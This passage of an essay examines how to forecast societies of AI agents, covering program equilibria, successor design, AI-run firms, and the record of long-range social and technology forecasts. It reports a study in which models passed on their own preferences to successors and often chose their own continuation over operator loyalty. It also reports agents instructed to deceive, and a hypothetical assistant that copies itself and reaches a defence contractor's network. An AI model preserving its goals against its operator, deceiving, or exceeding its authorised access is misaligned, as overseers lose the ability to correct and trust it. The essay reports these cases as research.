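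FairBot also shares with a program that shares with everyone, although it could get 5 units by hoarding. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also needs proof that the other program would hoard against one that always hoards. PrudentBot shares with FairBot and with itself, but hoards against the program that shares with everyone.

Programs could also simulate each other, but if both did only this, neither simulation would finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids the problem by sharing without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulating the other program and copying its choice. If the probability is 10%, two such programs run a chain of about ten nested programs on average and then share. A program that always hoards gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 units against one of them, less than the 3 it could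 get by cooperating. With three players, if each program simulated both of the others, each simulation would start an average of 1.8 more, and the number could grow without end.

These results show that cooperation is possible in a single meeting, but they do not show that it will happen. Two programs that always hoard are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by sharing alone. A forecaster therefore has to consider more outcomes when agents can read each other's code, much as when they meet repeatedly.

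Language models can already read and write such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, even after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names. Agents then wrote their own programs for repeated games after reading their opponents' previous programs. Some agents tried to maximise their scores, while the researchers told others either to avoid exploiting anyone or to deceive when that would raise their scores.

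Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the agents' scores to calculate which type would spread under competition. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could form a stable population. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their scores displaced both. The researchers guaranteed that each agent ran the code it displayed. Agents elsewhere would need a way to check this, since a program that displayed FairBot's code and then hoarded would get 5 units.

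### Choosing a successor's preferences

An agent that cannot offer a readable program might instead change its preferences or build a successor with different ones. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma build successors that value mutual sharing as much as 3 extra units of energy. If the other shares, a successor values sharing at 3 + 3 = 6 and hoarding at 5, so it shares. Mutual sharing is now an equilibrium, though mutual hoarding remains one. If the successors share, each original agent, which wanted only energy, gets 3 units instead of the 1 it would get from mutual hoarding.

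The agents must be able to inspect the successors. Otherwise each could secretly keep its old preferences and take 5 units. An analyst who later met the successors might wrongly conclude that the society had begun with cooperative values, when its founders had adopted them to get more energy. Hadfield and Koh point out that such changes could continue throughout a game, with each version of an agent choosing the preferences of the next. A forecast of the bargain that treats values as fixed would then leave out one of the things being bargained over.

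Hao and Ho tested how models would configure a more capable successor. The untrained models chose a successor that followed the human operator 96% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41% to 46% of the time. They chose a successor that would be their own continuation nearly as often, or more often. In another test, the models could pass on their own preferences or give the successor different ones, but could not let the operator decide. Even the untrained models passed on their own preferences in 98% of answers. These results give some support to the prediction that agents will try to preserve their goals, but they also show how much a model's apparent loyalty can depend on the choices it is offered.

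### Firms, property and states

Firms might grow much larger if AI agents did most of their work. Hadfield and Koh note that slow communication and employees' tendency to shirk limit firms staffed by people. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to design them not to shirk. In one model that Hadfield and Koh cite, a fall in organisational costs leads to a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

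However, AI could make it cheaper to deal with other firms. Suppose organising a task within a firm costs $10 and buying it from outside costs $12, so the firm does it itself. If AI lowers the internal cost to $4 and the outside cost to $2, the firm will buy from outside and may shrink, even though it has become much better at organising its own work. Program equilibria could lower the cost of buying from outside by making outsiders' promises easier to trust. A forecaster therefore has to compare the two costs.

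The law also has to decide who acted. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet. The copies work with agents from other companies, and some of these consult an outside service. Months later the FBI arrives, because one agent connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many actors were involved or which to punish.

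Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own but AI systems would run. Only agents with the company's digital certificate could spend its money or sign its contracts. The AI managers would need those resources to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Companies that chose these agents badly would lose money and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act as coherent agents that respond to fines, even if individual programs inside them come and go.

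Under this proposal, property would help create the units a forecaster needs. But selection might be slow, and a rich company could survive for a long time with managers who disagreed, as human companies do. Fines would also deter only managers who needed the money for their goals. A forecaster could identify the owners from the start, but a coherent company would emerge only if competition and the managers' incentives worked as expected.

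States have made people easier to count before. Hadfield and Koh describe how the Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to help collect taxes, and how Athenians had to register as citizens before they could own land or use the courts. A register of AI agents could serve similar purposes, but a blacklist would achieve little if a banned agent could start again as a new copy. Attaching each agent's record to a company with assets would make starting again more expensive.

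Boundaries between states might be harder to preserve. Shulman imagines two distrustful countries, each governed by copies from its own superorganism, that want to enforce a treaty on dangerous technology. They could send joint inspection teams everywhere, limit the inspectors to short public messages, and regularly reset them to earlier saved versions so that they could not carry secrets home. Each country could then admit the other's inspectors without revealing its defences. If many countries extended such arrangements, Shulman thinks they could combine into a singleton, even though each began by trying to protect itself from the others.

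## How well long-range forecasts of society have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast about the firms, states or treaties of software agents. But people have been forecasting human societies decades ahead for more than a century, and researchers have scored some of those forecasts. If most of them failed even though the forecasters understood people, there is less reason to trust forecasts about unfamiliar agents.

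### Technology

In 1967 the strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list with eight experts, who rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or better, which counted as accurate. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and business computing did best, while those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives did worst.

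In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson cites this review as evidence that forecasting can work. He says that 80% of the forecasts about computing and communication came true, and 50% of those about other technology. Both figures can't be right, because both are above the overall rate of 45%. Albright sorted the list into nine fields. If computing and communication made up a ninth of the list and 80% of those forecasts came true, then about 41% of the rest did.

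Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, because they wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. People who answer fairly hard general-knowledge questions with 90% confidence are usually right 70% to 80% of the time. However, nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same innovations, so we can't tell whether their 45% was a poor or a good score for such difficult questions.

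In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) reviewed Kahn and Wiener's work and concluded that anyone projecting past trends in 1966 would have underestimated the pace of change only in electronics. Some other innovations, such as automated department stores, were feasible but unwanted.

More recent forecasters have also underestimated some technologies and overestimated others. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, questioned 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. By September 2025 it could score 38 of its 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached it that July. Both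 groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50.

Individual forecasters in this tournament also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did no better than assuming the trend would continue.

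### Population and other numbers

Forecasters have done better with some totals. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual population was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was about 3% too high. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the true figure was about 370.

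Inertia explains much of this success, since most of the people alive in 2000 were already alive in 1980. A stricter test compares the predicted change with the actual change. By this test, the population forecast overestimated growth since 1975 by about 10%, and the carbon dioxide forecast overestimated the rise since 1972 by about a quarter. Those are still good results for forecasts 20 and 28 years ahead.

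A population that can copy itself has much less inertia than a human one. Suppose emulations double in number every month, but a forecaster expects them to double every two months. After a year there will be 4,096 times as many, but the forecaster will have predicted only 64 times as many. The same mistake about human beings, who recently took about 40 years to double, would make a one-year forecast less than 1% too low.

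### Customs and institutions

There is less evidence on forecasts of customs and institutions. Hanson's longest-range example is a 1900 article in the Ladies' Home Journal by John Elfreth Watkins, who asked American experts what their fields would achieve by 2001. Watkins predicted colour photographs sent from China within an hour, live pictures of distant events, and wireless telephones that could reach anywhere. But in his example of a wireless call, marriage is unchanged from 1900, with a husband in the middle of the Atlantic talking to his wife in her boudoir in Chicago.

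Watkins also expected Mexico and Nicaragua to join the United States, cities to outlaw building in blocks, and everyone to have a free university education. He did better in predicting free lunches and medical care for poor schoolchildren. His population forecast shows how a wrong guess about institutions can make a numerical forecast inaccurate. He expected 350 to 500 million people in "America and its possessions", but the United States had 281 million in 2000. With Mexico and Nicaragua, it would have had about 385 million, which is within his range.

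Alexander judges only 8 of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct, but the Saturday Evening Post (2011) called him a forecaster who deserves to be remembered. Most of the 28 headings cover several claims, so the score depends on who is judging. For example, Watkins wrote that "air-ships" would never compete with ships and surface vehicles for passengers, which is true of airships but false of aeroplanes.

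Watkins wrongly predicted that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were unnecessary. Alexander sees similar reasoning in Hanson's frequent assumption that competition will push ems towards the most efficient institutions, and he calls that assumption dangerous. Competition among ems might be much stronger than any pressure on English spelling, but Watkins's mistake shows that inefficiency alone is a weak reason to expect a custom to disappear.

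In 1998 Gallup and USA Today polled 1,055 Americans by telephone about what they expected by 2025. CNN's *Americans in 1998 tried to predict 2025. Here's what they got right* (2025) reports that most correctly expected a Black president, legal and commonplace gay marriage, and a deadly new disease. According to Evans and Saad's *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*, most wrongly expected a woman president, cures for cancer and AIDS, people routinely living to 100, and more crime. Most also correctly doubted that ordinary Americans would travel in space, that most people would work for themselves, that mass transit would largely replace cars, and that humans would make contact with aliens.

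On these twelve questions the majority was right seven times. Someone who answered "no" to everything would have been right nine times, but would have missed the Black president, gay marriage and the pandemic. A person in 1998 would have learned most from those three answers, so a simple score can favour the less useful forecaster.

Professional futurists have also found that customs can hold technology back. Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, graded 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in 1997. He thought food tailored to each person's health was becoming feasible but people were slow to accept it. However, he rated as "on track" a forecast that all advanced nations would use online voting, and compared doubts about online voting to earlier doubts about online banking. Most of those nations still don't hold national elections online, although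 Estonia has shown that it can be done.

### Experts over 25 years

A more careful test of forecasts about institutions began in 1988. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, chose matters that change slowly so that forecasters would have a fair chance of being right. In 1988 they asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they put similar questions to 34 people and added 40 questions about border changes and secessions. They could not score the last of the 25-year forecasts until 2022.

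They used the Brier score, which is

(f − x)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table shows average scores for the 25-year forecasts.

| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same base rate for every case | "No change" for every case |
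|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Beating the base rate was a real achievement, because the base rate is how often such events happened over the 25 years, which nobody could have known in advance. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that occurred within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the other forecasters.

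The evidence is still slight. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and only 15 forecasters were nuclear specialists. Tetlock and colleagues themselves attribute the success to easy questions in a calm period of history. Luck also affects the scores. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the non-specialists put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because there was no nuclear war, but a single one would have reversed the ranking.

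Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. A steady 10% risk every five years compounds to 41% over 25 years. This error would matter more in a society of fast emulations, which could live through a thousand years in one calendar year.

### How much the successes prove

Muehlhauser searched for a large, varied and carefully scored set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found none. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988, for instance, doesn't specify how reliable. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and often had little reason to expect that anyone would check their predictions. Luu, who scored individual futurists, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% but found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. These scores can't be compared directly with Albright's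 45%, because some futurists attempt much harder predictions than others.

Whether forecasters beat chance depends on how random guesses are defined. Hanson cites a 2013 scoring of a thousand technology forecasts that found them significantly better than random, even 10 to 25 years ahead. In the same year, Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses, though Muehlhauser is not convinced by their model of guessing. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology in 12 years and it arrives in 20, an error of 8 years. A random date from the next 50 years would miss by 13 years on average, so the forecast is better than chance. It is worse than chance if the random date must fall between 10 and 30 years ahead, because the average miss is then only 5 years.

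Alexander's more basic objection is that, apart from Watkins, the forecasters on Hanson's list of successes looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and made mostly simple numerical estimates, whereas *The Age of Em* describes an entire society. Hanson's list does include one broader case, Xanadu, a project to link documents electronically. Hanson took part from 1984 to 1993 and reports that its members correctly anticipated many key aspects of the Web. He also argues that few people seriously try to forecast the distant future partly because being right earns them little money or respect.

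This reply has some merit, because having few successes is weaker evidence if few people have tried. But it gives no positive reason to expect success. The members of Xanadu were also trying to build the kind of system they described, and they were predicting how human readers and writers would use it.

Every case in this record has human agents. Watkins could assume that people in 2000 would want warm houses, fresh fruit in winter and news from abroad. One participant in 1997 correctly singled out South Asia and North Korea as the main nuclear risks, arguing that sanctions could not overcome nationalist passions there. That judgement relied on knowing how threats and pride affect people. The record therefore shows how well forecasters cope with new technology and the passage of time when the agents stay much the same. It leaves open whether anyone can forecast a society whose members could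 delete themselves without regret or prove that they will keep a promise.

Failures in this record are more informative than successes. If specialists could not beat other forecasters on borders between human states, they have little reason to expect better results for states run by copies. Forecasts that depend less on motives may be an exception. For example, the cost of batteries and solar cells, which Hanson mentions, has fallen fairly regularly as total production has grown, and the same might happen in factories run by ems or AI systems.

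### Forecasting digital minds

Some researchers have begun to forecast societies with non-human members. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who reported no specific expertise. The questions covered only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

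The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that someone would create one was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Only 12% of respondents put the chance of this ever happening below 50%. Asked to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds to match the total welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of that first creation.

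Respondents agreed much less about what this society would be like. The median respondent expected 10% of digital minds to be designed for social contact with humans, but about a third expected more than half to be. Respondents were also split over whether digital minds would be created deliberately or as a by-product, whether their lives would be good or bad on balance, and whether their rights would become a major political issue within ten years.

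Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Their date has some support from a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent also expected a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. But the American public gave the same median date, so the agreement may reflect a widely shared guess rather than specialist knowledge.

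Shiller uses two methods to estimate how many digital minds there will be. The first adds up demand across uses, such as virtual friends or office workers, with a separate estimate of how widely people will adopt each one. The second projects how much computing power there will be and what share of it could run digital minds. Together they suggest billions of digital minds by 2050. Computing power is unlikely to be the main limit, so the number depends more on how comfortable people are with human-like AI.

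The 95% range covers several powers of ten. In a typical outcome, most digital minds are companions, secretaries and game characters, whose numbers depend on how many people want them. But simulated people and replacements for office workers make up most of the expected total, because there is a small chance of enormous numbers of them. Suppose there will certainly be 2 billion companions, and there is a 10% chance of 100 billion simulated people and otherwise none. The most likely society then consists entirely of companions, although the expected number of simulated people is 10 billion.

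These figures can't be used to check the survey's, because Shiller counts systems with visible traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, whether or not they experience anything. A society could have billions of digital minds by that definition and none by Caviola and Saad's.

### When experts disagree

If one expert puts an event at 5% and another at 60%, at least one of them is a poor guide to it. Their disagreement doesn't show that the event is unpredictable, since one of them may have better reasons. Experts may also disagree even when they expect the same future. Two people could expect exactly the same machines but disagree about whether the machines will have good lives, because they hold different theories of consciousness or welfare.

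Discussion does not always bring forecasters into agreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first results of the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute later scored. Specialists were more worried than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI. After four months of argument, with incentives to share their best reasons, neither group had changed the other's views much. Track records have not settled the disagreement either, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions scored so far and their estimates of risk by 2100.

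Agreement among forecasters can be equally weak evidence that they are right. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at 40% on average, and other forecasters put it at 42%, but nobody can score those forecasts until 2097. The median answer in a survey may be more accurate than most individual answers, but it cannot remove a bias that most respondents share, such as a tendency to think digital minds are likely because they chose to study them.

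### Scenarios instead of forecasts

Scenario planners try to avoid this difficulty by preparing for several futures without choosing one. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission whose studies led to *The Year 2000*, described its purpose as sketching "alternative futures", the likely results of different choices, so that policymakers could understand them (quoted in American Scientist, 1998). Kahn and Wiener also said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although their book contained the 100 forecasts that Albright later scored.

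Planners usually settle on a few contrasting scenarios, as the Government Office for Science did for AI. An organisation can then test each of its plans against every scenario and watch for early signs of which one is coming true. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Road to 2012* (1993) sketched three broad directions for the next twenty years, called New Empires, Market World and Global Incoherence. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* (2008), written for American policymakers, also used scenarios to stimulate strategic thinking.

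This approach can reveal that a plan works only if the future resembles the present. It can also turn up a precaution that is cheap and useful in every story, and the planners then don't need to know which story is likeliest. But many choices do depend on the odds. Suppose a government is deciding whether to let software agents own property. A ban would bring a benefit of 10 in every scenario, while permission would bring 20 in most of them and a loss of 100 in one. If p is the probability of the bad scenario, permission is worth

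20(1 − p) − 100p = 20 − 120p

which is more than 10 only if p is below about 8%. Planners who refuse to estimate p could choose the ban because its worst result is better. They would then have to make the same choice if the bad scenario had a one-in-a-million chance.

Planners who give no probabilities also lose the chance to learn from their mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues could show that nuclear specialists had an advantage and border specialists did not, because both groups had given probabilities. Hines writes that futurists who are asked about their record often try to steer the conversation away from accuracy and say that their forecasts are meant to stimulate thought. Thinking about a wrong scenario can be useful, but a client who hears only this answer can't tell a good futurist from a bad one.

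Planners base their scenarios on their own ideas of what could happen. A plan that works in all three of their scenarios may still fail in a fourth they didn't consider, and they are more likely to miss such a scenario when the agents' values and powers are unfamiliar.
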